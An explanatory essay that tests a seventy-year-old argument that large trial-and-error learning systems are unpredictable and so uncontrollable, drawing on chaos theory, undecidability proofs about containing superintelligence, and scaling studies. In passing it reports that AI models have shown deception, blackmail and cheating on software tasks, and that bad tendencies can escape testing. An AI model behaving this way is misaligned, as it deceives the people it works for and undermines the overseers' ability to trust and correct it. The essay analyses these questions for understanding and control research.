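# Are large, highly parallel trial-and-error learning systems unpredictable, and does that make them hard to control?

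## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a numerical score for it, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Programs that learned this way have matched or beaten the best human players at chess, Go and several video games, and AI companies now use the same method to train language models to reason, write software and prove theorems. According to an argument older than any of these systems, this kind of learning, on a large enough scale, must produce machines that nobody can predict or, therefore, control.

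The argument rarely appears in full. Different writers contributed parts of it over about seventy years, but none of them defended all of it. The version below is a reconstruction from their work.

1. General ability comes from trial and error, not from design.
2. At the scale that general ability requires, trial-and-error learning is highly parallel: a great many things happen at once.
3. A highly parallel learning system is highly non-linear, meaning that its outputs do not change in proportion to changes in its inputs.
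4. Nobody can predict a highly non-linear system.
5. Nobody can control what nobody can predict.

Control here means keeping a system's behaviour within chosen limits, including by correcting or stopping it. The last two steps look too strong as stated, but weaker versions of both have had serious defenders.

### Where the premises come from

The proposal to teach a machine general ability instead of designing it goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) suggested writing a simple program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely. Turing had tried this on one such machine but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher to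 be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able, to some extent, to predict the pupil's behaviour. He thus distinguished between not understanding the mechanism and being unable to predict the behaviour, which later versions of the argument tend to treat as the same thing.

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the fear of losing control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His main example was the checkers-playing programs developed at IBM. Such a program rated each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best fitted wins rather than losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could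 beat its programmer with tactics the programmer might not have foreseen at all. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Speed alarmed Wiener. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that this understanding might come too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, and a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Human criticism of a fast machine can stay ineffective "until long after it is relevant". This reasoning doesn't depend on parallelism or non-linearity. Wiener remarked in passing that the program could weight factors linearly or non-linearly, and the surprise came either way.

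Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered in the journal *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, barring malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. Samuel was right about where the rules come from, but this doesn't answer Wiener, whose point was about foresight. A person can write a rule without working out everything that follows from it, as when a checkers program beats its own programmer.

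The middle of the argument, from parallel to non-linear to unpredictable, comes mostly from Kevin Kelly, then an editor at *Wired* magazine. In *Out of Control*, Kelly (1994) contrasted machines that work step by step, like clocks, with "swarm" systems such as a bee colony, an economy, a brain or a network of parallel computers. In a swarm, thousands of units respond to their neighbours without central control. Kelly considered swarms adaptable and resilient, but he listed among their drawbacks that they are "noncontrollable", "nonpredictable" and "nonunderstandable". He wrote of parallel software that "you can't check such nonlinearity for flaws since it's all hidden corners". He also connected these ideas to learning. He expected engineers to breed large programs instead of writing them, keeping whichever variants performed best, and he expected that nobody would understand the results.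 The introduction to Hillis's *Close to Singularity*, a chapter on the computer designer Danny Hillis, presents the same breeding of programs on massively parallel machines as a possible route to the first machine that truly thinks.

Some of Kelly's terms mean less than they seem to. He used "noncontrollable" to mean that no authority is in charge. He compared guiding such a system to herding, where a shepherd cannot command the herd but can still get it where he wants by pushing at a few points. He explained "sensitive to initial conditions" as an effect out of proportion to its cause, which is the definition of non-linearity. Mathematicians use the phrase to describe chaos, a narrower property in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

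Kelly had written that networks convey "a power beyond understanding". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed his book for *Technology Review* and restated this to mean that networks have many interconnected parts and that their behaviour is in general "difficult to analyze mathematically" (Mitchell 1995). She found the mystical version anti-scientific because it leaves out the goal of explaining how such systems work. Her restatement also weakens the argument that these systems are unpredictable. If a system is difficult to analyse, people may still run experiments on it, fit curves to its behaviour and build partial theories. The claim that prediction is impossible needs Kelly's stronger wording, which rules all of this out.

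One of Kelly's own examples supports Mitchell on this point. Hillis proposed to evolve software for flying aeroplanes while thousands of small parasitic programs tried to make it crash, and he told Kelly that he would rather fly with the survivor than with software he had written himself. This was only a proposal, but Hillis was betting that people can learn from heavy testing how a program will behave, even when nobody can read its code.

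The last step, from unpredictable to uncontrollable, is now common among people who build AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models are "very unpredictable" and that his company grows them more than it builds them. He added, "So controlling them, making them reliable, is very difficult." *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the point and lists observed misbehaviour, including deception, blackmail and cheating on software tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that systems become less predictable the more they reason. Amodei's claim that control is very difficult is weaker than the fifth premise, which requires control to be impossible.

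### How trial-and-error learning works

Picture a machine with two buttons. The left button pays one point on 80 per cent of presses and the right button on 40 per cent. The learner knows neither figure. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, consists of a single number *p*, the probability of pressing left, which starts at 50 per cent. Learning is then a loop:

1. Try: press a button at random, left with probability *p*.
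2. Score: receive the reward *r*, which is 1 if the button paid and 0 if it did not.
3. Adjust: compare the reward with a benchmark, say 0.5. If the reward is higher, make that button more likely next time; if it is lower, make it less likely.

One standard rule makes the adjustment through a quantity *D*, which measures how strongly the learner leans to the left, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)). *D* starts at 0. It changes by 2(*r* − 0.5)(1 − *p*) after a left press and by −2(*r* − 0.5)*p* after a right press. If the learner's first press is on the left and brings a reward, *D* rises to 0.5 and *p* to 62 per cent. A second rewarded left press raises *p* to 71 per cent. But the left button gives no reward one time in five. If that had happened on the first press, *p* would have dropped to 38 per cent and the learner would have favoured the worse button.

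This kind of luck determines the order of events but not their general direction. Averaged over both buttons and all payoffs, *D* changes by 0.8*p*(1 − *p*) per press. This is positive when *p* is between 0 and 1, so the learner drifts towards the better button, fastest when it is undecided and slowly when it is nearly certain.

Even this toy example is non-linear. A rewarded left press adds 12 percentage points to *p* when *p* is 50 per cent, but less than a quarter of a point when *p* is 95 per cent. The learner's current policy also determines what it experiences next, which separates reinforcement learning from learning on a fixed set of examples. If it learns to avoid the left button, it gathers little evidence about that button.

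Real tasks are longer. A game of checkers takes dozens of moves and the reward may come only at the end, so the adjustment has to spread credit or blame over every move. Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout. A number called the random seed determines the chance elements in a training run, and an experimenter can repeat a run changing only the seed.

In modern systems the policy is a neural network. Cotra (2021) describes how such a network works in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A popular function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training calculates whether a small increase in each weight would help or hurt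 performance, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once, each in the direction that helps. The largest networks of 2021 already had hundreds of billions of weights, compared with the two-button learner's single *D*.

Engineers include the non-linear function because without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent very little. The premise that large learning systems are non-linear is therefore true, but it is equally true of a network with ten weights. Non-linearity alone cannot explain why large systems would be harder to predict than small ones.

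### How much of a current model comes from trial and error?

Companies build today's language models in stages. In the first and largest, called pre-training, the network is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and learns to predict how each passage continues. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on people's judgements of its answers or on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds.

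Pre-training differs from the two-button loop because every example includes the right answer, which is the next word in the text. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives no more information than the total number of them, so a child learning a poem this way would be punished many times. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels of instruction as well, a role that human text now fills.

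Whether general ability "comes from trial and error" then depends on how broadly one defines the term. Cotra defines it broadly, describing all machine learning as a trial-and-error search for a working program, as opposed to writing the program directly. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a similarly broad process, which he calls "black-box trial-and-error": a system tries something, learns how well it did or what would have been better, and adjusts, until after enough tries it is good at the task without anyone knowing how it does it. He cites natural selection as a precedent, since it favoured reproduction but produced humans, who invented birth control. On this broad definition the premise is about right, because engineers design the network and the training procedure but not the skills that result.

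If only reinforcement learning counts as trial and error, the premise fits current models badly, because their breadth comes mostly from human writing. Amodei adds that pre-training gives a model a wide range of humanlike "personas", and that researchers believe later training selects among these more than it creates new goals. If they are right, reinforcement learning starts from humanlike behavior, and knowing what people write should help in guessing what behavior it will produce. This may hold less well as the later stage of training grows.

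David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect that growth. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the supply of high-quality human data is close to exhausted in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitation cannot take a system past what people already know. A learner's own experience has neither limit, since it improves as the learner does. Their strongest example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, which human mathematicians had built up over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. Silver and Sutton would also like rewards to depend more on measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, and less on a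 human judge's opinion of the action beforehand. Sutton had made a related argument in a 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson". As The Decoder summarises it, the biggest leaps in AI came from machines that learned with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge.

However, their own history of the field counts against this. They write that reinforcement learning mastered Go, poker and StarCraft inside simulators but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. The breadth came from language models trained on human data. AlphaProof started from human proofs and does only mathematics. A clean test would be a broadly capable system trained without human data, and Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build one. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe its plan for a "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.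 The system is to discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training.

Silver and Sutton accept part of the argument's conclusion. They say that agents that act on their own for long periods give people "fewer opportunities" to intervene, and that systems that leave human ways of thinking behind may be harder to interpret. But they do not conclude that such agents are beyond control. They argue that people can revise a badly chosen reward when signs of trouble appear, and that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow the agents' progress. The strongest recent advocates of learning from experience therefore accept the first premise and reject the fifth.

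### Three meanings of "parallel"

Kelly uses "parallel" to describe a brain, an ant colony and a population of competing programs. These are different arrangements, and inferring that a system is unpredictable because it is parallel may be valid for only some of them.

Parallelism can occur inside a single network. Thousands of units in a layer compute their weighted sums at the same time, and the next layer combines the results. The network has one policy and one set of weights, and "parallel" describes how the computer carries out the calculation.

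"Parallel" can also mean that many copies gather experience for one learner. Kelly's example is a method that Alberto Colorni, Marco Dorigo and Vittorio Maniezzo devised in Milan for finding a short route through many cities. Simulated ants wander from city to city and leave trails that fade less on shorter paths. Other ants tend to follow strong trails, and after about 5,000 rounds the colony settles on a fairly good route. The advantage of adding ants peaked at one ant per city. Large-scale reinforcement learning is similar in that many copies of the same policy attempt tasks at once, and a single update pools their results.

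In Hillis's scheme, by contrast, each learner's task keeps changing because the learners adapt to one another. As the flight programs improve, earlier parasites stop being a threat, and as the parasites improve, flight programs that used to work crash. The two-button learner's task stays the same because the rewards from its buttons don't change.

### Five things one might want to predict

"Unpredictable" is just as loose. A person who asks whether a learning system is predictable could have any of these in mind:

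- The course of training: the path the policy takes from start to finish. For the two-button learner this is the whole sequence of values of *p*, which changes with the random seed.
- The average score: how well the trained system does over many attempts. A two-button learner that has settled on the left button will average close to 0.8 points per press, whatever path it took.
- The onset of an ability: the size of model or amount of training at which a system can first do something that smaller or less trained ones could not, such as multiply long numbers.
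- A trait: a lasting tendency that shows across many situations, such as honesty, or seeking reward for its own sake.
- A single action: what the system will do next, in this situation.

People who disagree about prediction are often talking about different items on this list. Wiener's programmer could not have predicted the machine's next move, but after twenty hours of training he could have made a sensible guess about who would win. Amodei writes in the same essay that AI systems are unpredictable and that they get "predictably better" at nearly every measurable cognitive skill with more computing power and training. These claims are consistent because the improvement is in average scores, while the misbehaviour he lists concerns traits and single actions.

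People worried about control usually care about a model's traits and single actions, and a good forecast of its average score may be of little help in predicting these. Testing is also of limited help, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Amodei warns that a bad tendency can therefore form during training without showing up in tests or small-scale use.

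## Does being non-linear make a learning system unpredictable?

The fourth premise, that nobody can predict a highly non-linear system, sounds plausible mostly because people run non-linearity together with three stronger properties:

- Chaos: the system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.
- Computational irreducibility: no shortcut leads to the result, so the only way to learn what the process will do is to run it step by step.
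- Undecidability: no single procedure can answer a certain yes-or-no question correctly for every case, however long it runs.

Each of these limits prediction, but none follows from non-linearity. For example, the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 2*x*(1 − *x*) is non-linear, since its graph is a parabola. Repeating it from 0.2 gives 0.32, 0.435, 0.492 and 0.4999. Repeating it from 0.3 gives 0.42, 0.487, 0.4997 and 0.5000. Over those four steps, the gap between the two sequences shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.0001. Every starting point between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5, so we can predict the long-run value without knowing where the sequence started.

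Similarly, once the two-button learner leans towards the better button, two copies of it with slightly different values of *D* drift closer together on average.

### The logistic map

Replacing the 2 with a 4 gives the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), which mathematicians call the logistic map. Its graph is also a parabola, only taller, but starting from 0.2, the values go to 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822 and 0.585, and they never settle.

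A small gap between two nearby starting points grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For this rule λ is exactly ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gap doubles on average with each step. If a forecaster knows the starting value to within one ten-millionth, the error has to grow a millionfold to reach 0.1. That takes about 20 doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 20 steps. Each additional ten or so steps requires measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely.

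The same forecaster can predict the sequence's long-run statistics exactly. For almost every starting value, the share of time that the sequence spends below a level *c* is (2/π) arcsin √*c*, which is 20.5 per cent for *c* = 0.1. The forecaster can calculate this share even after losing track of the path, and without ever measuring the starting value. Statistics such as a system's average score can therefore be predictable even when single paths are not.

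The logistic map also shows that a chaotic system need not be irreducible. Its value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ = arcsin √*x* and *x* is the starting value. Anyone with the exact starting value could calculate step 1,000 without calculating the steps before it. But each extra step ahead requires about one more binary digit of the starting value.

*A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) makes the same point about a closely related map, which discards the leading binary digits of a number as it runs. An observer who can measure enough digits can predict it easily. Chaos is strictly a property of infinitely long behaviour, and over any finite time the unpredictability depends on how well the observer can measure.

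Long-run unpredictability doesn't require chaos either. According to *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013), it eventually becomes impossible to forecast any chaotic system to a fixed accuracy, however small the uncertainty about its starting point, but the same is true of some systems that are not chaotic. One example is repeated doubling, *x* → 2*x*, which is linear, yet any error in the starting value doubles at every step. It isn't chaotic because the numbers grow without limit, whereas a chaotic system stays within bounds.

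### When a small change to a policy has a large effect

In reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation, which then determines the next action. This loop can be chaotic too, which may make learning itself harder. Most methods depend on estimating a slope, meaning how the score responds to a small change in the weights. The slope is that of a landscape in which each location is a policy and the height is its score. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) showed in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that in some tasks this landscape has no slope to estimate.

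The argument compares two exponential rates. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, so a point of reward *t* steps from now counts as only γᵗ points, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. After a small change to the policy, the gap between the old path and the new one grows like e^(λ*t*), while the weight on step *t* shrinks like γᵗ. If λ is less than −ln γ, the weight shrinks faster than the gap grows, and a small change in the policy makes a proportionally small change in the score. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the effect on the score keeps growing with each step until the gap is as wide as the system allows. The landscape can then become fractal, meaning it stays rough however closely one looks.

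For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step, so a gap that doubles every 69 steps is enough to reach it. For γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.105, and the gap must double every six or seven steps. Weaker chaos is therefore enough to reach the threshold when a learner looks further ahead.

Wang and colleagues' simplest example is the logistic map with the policy's single adjustable number in place of the 4. As they raised γ, the graph of total cost against that number became increasingly jagged. They then tried three standard simulated tasks. The graph was smooth for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, and rough for the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum known for chaos. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, it was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but had no usable slope at γ = 0.99.

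Above the threshold, the landscape can be fractal, but it isn't always. If every state earns the same reward, for example, the landscape is flat whatever the dynamics. It is also smooth when the number of possible states is finite, or when rollouts have a fixed maximum length and the underlying dynamics are smooth. A language model chooses each piece of text from a finite list, and its rollouts have a maximum length, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

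However, a length limit may not help much in practice. Wang and colleagues computed their graphs from only the first 1,000 steps, and the graphs still looked jagged. A landscape can be mathematically smooth but still too steep and wrinkled to predict much about a policy from the slope a short distance away.

### How chaotic are trained policies?

Young and Pugeault (2024) measured the exponents directly in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used three leading learning algorithms to train controllers for seven simulated tasks, from moving a point mass to making a two-legged walker run, with three random seeds for each combination. Then they nudged the state of each system by 0.0001 and tracked how the gap between the nudged and original runs changed over 1,000 steps.

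Without a controller, the exponent was zero in every task, so the chaos came from the learned control. In the three simple tasks, two of the algorithms produced negative exponents, meaning the nudge died away. This makes sense, because these tasks reward holding the system in one place. In the four tasks with a walker or a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaos.

Young and Pugeault published the exponents for one algorithm, Dreamer V3, task by task. They ranged from 0.015 for swinging up a pole on a cart to 0.169 for keeping the walker upright, where a gap doubles about every four steps. All seven exceed 0.01, the threshold for the value of γ used in training, 0.99. For the walking task, which has an exponent of 0.161, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a very weak guarantee. Making a change to the policy a million times smaller reduces the upper limit on its effect on the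 score by a factor of only about 2.4.

The walker still averaged 949 points out of a possible 1,000 on the walking task and 973 on the standing task. No one could forecast its exact posture a few hundred steps ahead, but its average score was easy to estimate from test runs.

Some runs fall far below the average, though. When another of the algorithms controlled the walker, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the paths diverge after about 50 steps, and some paths earned far less reward than others. Young and Pugeault point out that an attacker could feed the controller small errors to steer the walker onto the bad paths. The worst run may matter more than the average when a robot works near people.

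They also found that designers can reduce the chaos. They had Dreamer V3 predict several possible futures during training and penalised it when these spread apart. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks and rose in the pole-swinging task. For the standing walker it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the average score dropped by 11 points. The penalty removed chaos completely only in the point-mass task. Still, the amount of chaos in a trained system depends partly on what the training rewards, which suggests that non-linearity alone doesn't determine it. These tasks all involve simulated bodies in continuous motion, and there is no good reason to expect the same numbers for language models.

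### Learning the spread of outcomes

If nobody can forecast a single rollout, a learner may do better by estimating how likely each outcome is. Many algorithms estimate only the average total reward from each situation onward. A "distributional" algorithm estimates the probability of each possible total. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) examines whether this helps when the environment is chaotic.

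They proved two bounds on how much total reward can differ between two nearby starting states. For single paths, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the distributions of total reward, the difference is at most *K*ᴿ/(1 − γ*K*ᴾ) times the distance between the states, provided γ*K*ᴾ is less than 1. Here γ is the discount factor, and *K*ᴿ and *K*ᴾ measure how sharply the reward and the probabilities of the next state change from state to state.

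The advantage disappears if the system has no randomness and the learner sees its state perfectly, because *K*ᴾ is then the rate at which single paths separate. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that practical problems nearly always include some noise, from imperfect sensors or from the learner's own experiments. A little randomness blurs the fine detail that makes chaotic paths so sensitive. Their result therefore applies to noisy chaos and does not guarantee that the statistics of every chaotic system are well behaved.

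The experiments gave modest support. The distributional algorithm did about as well as its ordinary counterpart in two of the four environments, where the learner could calm the chaos by its own actions. It had a clearer advantage in the other two, where a weak swimmer had to reach a goal through chaotic currents it could not calm. But a third algorithm, PPO, learned in about a fifth of the time, and neither of the others beat its final reward except on the logistic map. PPO estimates only averages, but it chooses its actions with some randomness. Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite later work by Wang and others showing that this randomness smooths a fractal landscape, which helps explain why ordinary methods often succeed in chaotic tasks.

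### Does powerful learning rule out shortcuts?

Even someone who could measure everything perfectly would face another obstacle to prediction. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argued that learning systems get their power from processes whose results can only be found by running every step. He based this argument on experiments with very simple learners.

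One experiment used a grid of cells in place of the neural network. Each cell applied one of two fixed rules to the colours of its neighbours. The system learned by trial and error, switching the rule in one random cell at a time and keeping the switch unless it made the result worse. The goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The method succeeded, and different sequences of random switches led to different solutions. A person can build a simple solution by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the system usually found a complicated one that happened to work.

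Wolfram concludes that machine learning finds something that fits the goal among the many complicated behaviours simple programs can produce, rather than constructing a mechanism as an engineer would. He expects much of this behaviour to be irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut for predicting it. He infers that people can guarantee in advance what a system will do only if its behaviour has shortcuts, but that a system limited to such behaviour cannot use the full power of computation.

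If Wolfram is right, Wiener's worry about speed becomes more serious, because no one could forecast the machine's exact behaviour before it happened. But Wolfram's argument does not fully support the fourth premise. He expects the processes inside his learners to be irreducible but does not prove that they are. More importantly, his learners were predictable in one useful respect. When he trained grids to compute a simple mathematical function, different sequences of random switches produced different grids, but nearly all of them computed the function accurately. He could therefore have predicted that a grid would compute the function, though not how.

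Wolfram also allows for what he calls pockets of reducibility, regularities that people can find inside an irreducible process. The molecules of a gas move in ways too complicated to follow, but the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. Large learning systems likewise often produce smooth training curves. Wolfram admits it is unclear whether such regularities will concern the things people care about.

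Engineers can also test an irreducible process. Even if running it is the only way to find out what it does, they can run a copy first, in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The test takes as much computing as the real run, and it covers only the situations they think to try.

### What undecidability does and doesn't forbid

Undecidability is the strongest of the four properties. For the logistic map, an exact measurement of the starting value would be enough to predict any later step. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes Cristopher Moore's result that some physical systems with as few as three degrees of freedom can imitate any computer. No general method can answer every question about such a system's long-term behaviour, even with exact knowledge of how it began.

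*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Suppose a perfect checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original finishes, so the checker could be used to determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

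A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 extends the point to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can run any program and that the state of the world may supply it with any input. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee containment.

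The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), mainly on the grounds that the theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers need to understand one particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

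CSER also suggests that engineers could build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but that looks less realistic now that companies routinely let their models write and execute code. Its better reply is that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as Turing observed, but people don't choose programs at random, and others can often anticipate what they will do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

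A time limit removes the undecidability. There may be no general method for deciding whether a program will ever take a forbidden action, but we can find out whether it will do so within its first million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps. For an AI that acts in the world, this would also require simulating how the world responds, which is a serious practical difficulty but a separate one from the undecidability in the proof.

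Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate answers are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. Their definition of containment requires the guard to stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one, so the proof does not cover a guard that blocks every action it cannot verify as harmless. Such a guard would block some useful actions, and how many is an engineering question.

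One of their examples shows that a particular case can be solved even when the general problem can't. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify it for every size. When they wrote, the answer for five-state machines was unknown. The best candidate, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other tiny machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the candidate was the busy beaver. Solving this one case took 35 years, even though the machine is far simpler than any neural network in use.

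## Does running many copies in parallel add noise or remove it?

Parallelism makes learning steadier when many copies of one policy attempt tasks separately and the learner pools their results. This counts against the argument's third premise, that a highly parallel learning system is highly non-linear and therefore hard to predict. The steadying effect may not extend to learners that adapt to one another.

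At the start, when *p* is 50 per cent, a single press by the two-button learner has a 70 per cent chance of raising *D* by 0.5 and a 30 per cent chance of lowering it by 0.5, which is the wrong way. If 100 copies press at once and *D* changes by the average of their adjustments, the expected change is still 0.2 upwards, but the typical error around it shrinks from 0.46 to 0.046. The averaged update goes the wrong way only about once in 100,000 times.

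In general, the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent rollouts, so a hundredfold increase in rollouts cuts the error tenfold. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared training a language model on one attempt at each of many prompts with training it on eight attempts at each of an eighth as many prompts, which keeps the number of rollouts the same. The second method gave noisier updates because attempts at the same prompt are not fully independent.

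Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the copies share. If a faulty counter credits the wrong button, a million copies will learn the wrong lesson more reliably than one copy would, which makes the bad outcome more predictable.

### How much pooling is worthwhile?

Engineers call the set of examples or rollouts behind one update a batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when a larger batch stops helping. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves performance fastest. Their "gradient noise scale", in its simplest form, is

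*N* = *V*/|*G*|²,

where |*G*| is the length of the true gradient and *V* is the variance of the estimate from a single example, summed over all the weights. With a batch of size *B*, the best possible update makes 1/(1 + *N*/*B*) of the progress that a noiseless one would make. A batch much smaller than *N* is mostly noise, and doubling it nearly doubles the progress. When *B* equals *N*, the update makes half the maximum progress, and well beyond that point extra copies are mostly wasted.

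For the two-button learner, *N* is about 5 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 32 when *p* is 95 per cent. *N* grows because the true gradient shrinks faster than the noise as the learner becomes more certain. McCandlish and colleagues saw similar growth in real networks. Across their tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 images, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for a system learning the team video game Dota 2.

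In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a language model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem, and varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096. Up to 1,024, the learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against the total number of answers, and the size of the measured gradient fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as expected when noise dominates. The model reached the target score after 120 updates with 128 problems per update and after 15 updates with 1,024, using 122,880 answers in both cases. At 2,048 and above, it needed 60 per cent more answers.

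These curves matched only because the team also raised the learning rate, the size of each step, with the square root of the batch. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more answers. Li and colleagues also saw little difference between eight answers per problem and sixteen answers to half as many problems, so overlap may do little harm in that range. People can therefore multiply the number of copies over a wide range and still predict the average score. But the team points out that two runs with matching scores may have learned different policies.

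### Why wide networks resemble one another

Random variation also tends to average out inside a single network when its layers are wide. Training starts from random weights, which differ from seed to seed, but each unit in a wide layer contributes only a small share of the output.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* that the variance in a network's outputs between random seeds is inversely proportional to the network's width. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the typical difference. Wide enough networks followed the same training curve and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test items. This took a width of about 128 for a simple image task, about 512 for a harder one and about 4,000 for a modest language task. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

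The agreement weakened on harder tasks and later in training. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the differences between seeds, but the average still performed worse than one wide network, so the narrow networks also had a weakness in common.

Mathematicians study these effects by letting the width go to infinity. The result depends on how the starting weights and step sizes change with width. In one such limit, the neural tangent kernel, every weight moves so little that the network's features, meaning the patterns its hidden units respond to, stay as they were at the random start. The network can still fit data by combining these fixed features in new proportions, and its training becomes simple enough to analyse exactly. But *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) calls the inability to learn new features a "fatal weakness" of the limit as a model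 of real networks. Pre-training clearly helps language models, but *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) notes that it would be futile in this limit, because further training would work no better on a pre-trained network than on a random one.

A different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, lets features keep changing at infinite width. Vyas and colleagues used it in their experiments, so wide networks can make similar predictions and still learn features. But their networks all learned from fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, each training run also gathers its own data, which is another reason runs with different seeds differ.

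### Rounding errors

Parallel hardware does add one kind of noise. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model computes a huge number of sums to choose each token (a word or piece of a word), and graphics processors (GPUs) divide these sums among many cores.

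In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that identical prompts get different answers mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same digits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server follows fixed rules, but the user can't see how many other requests it is handling.

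The company sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, on the setting that always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Rounding can change a token only where the top two candidates are almost tied, but after a change the model generates every later token from a different text.

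Thinking Machines then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies.

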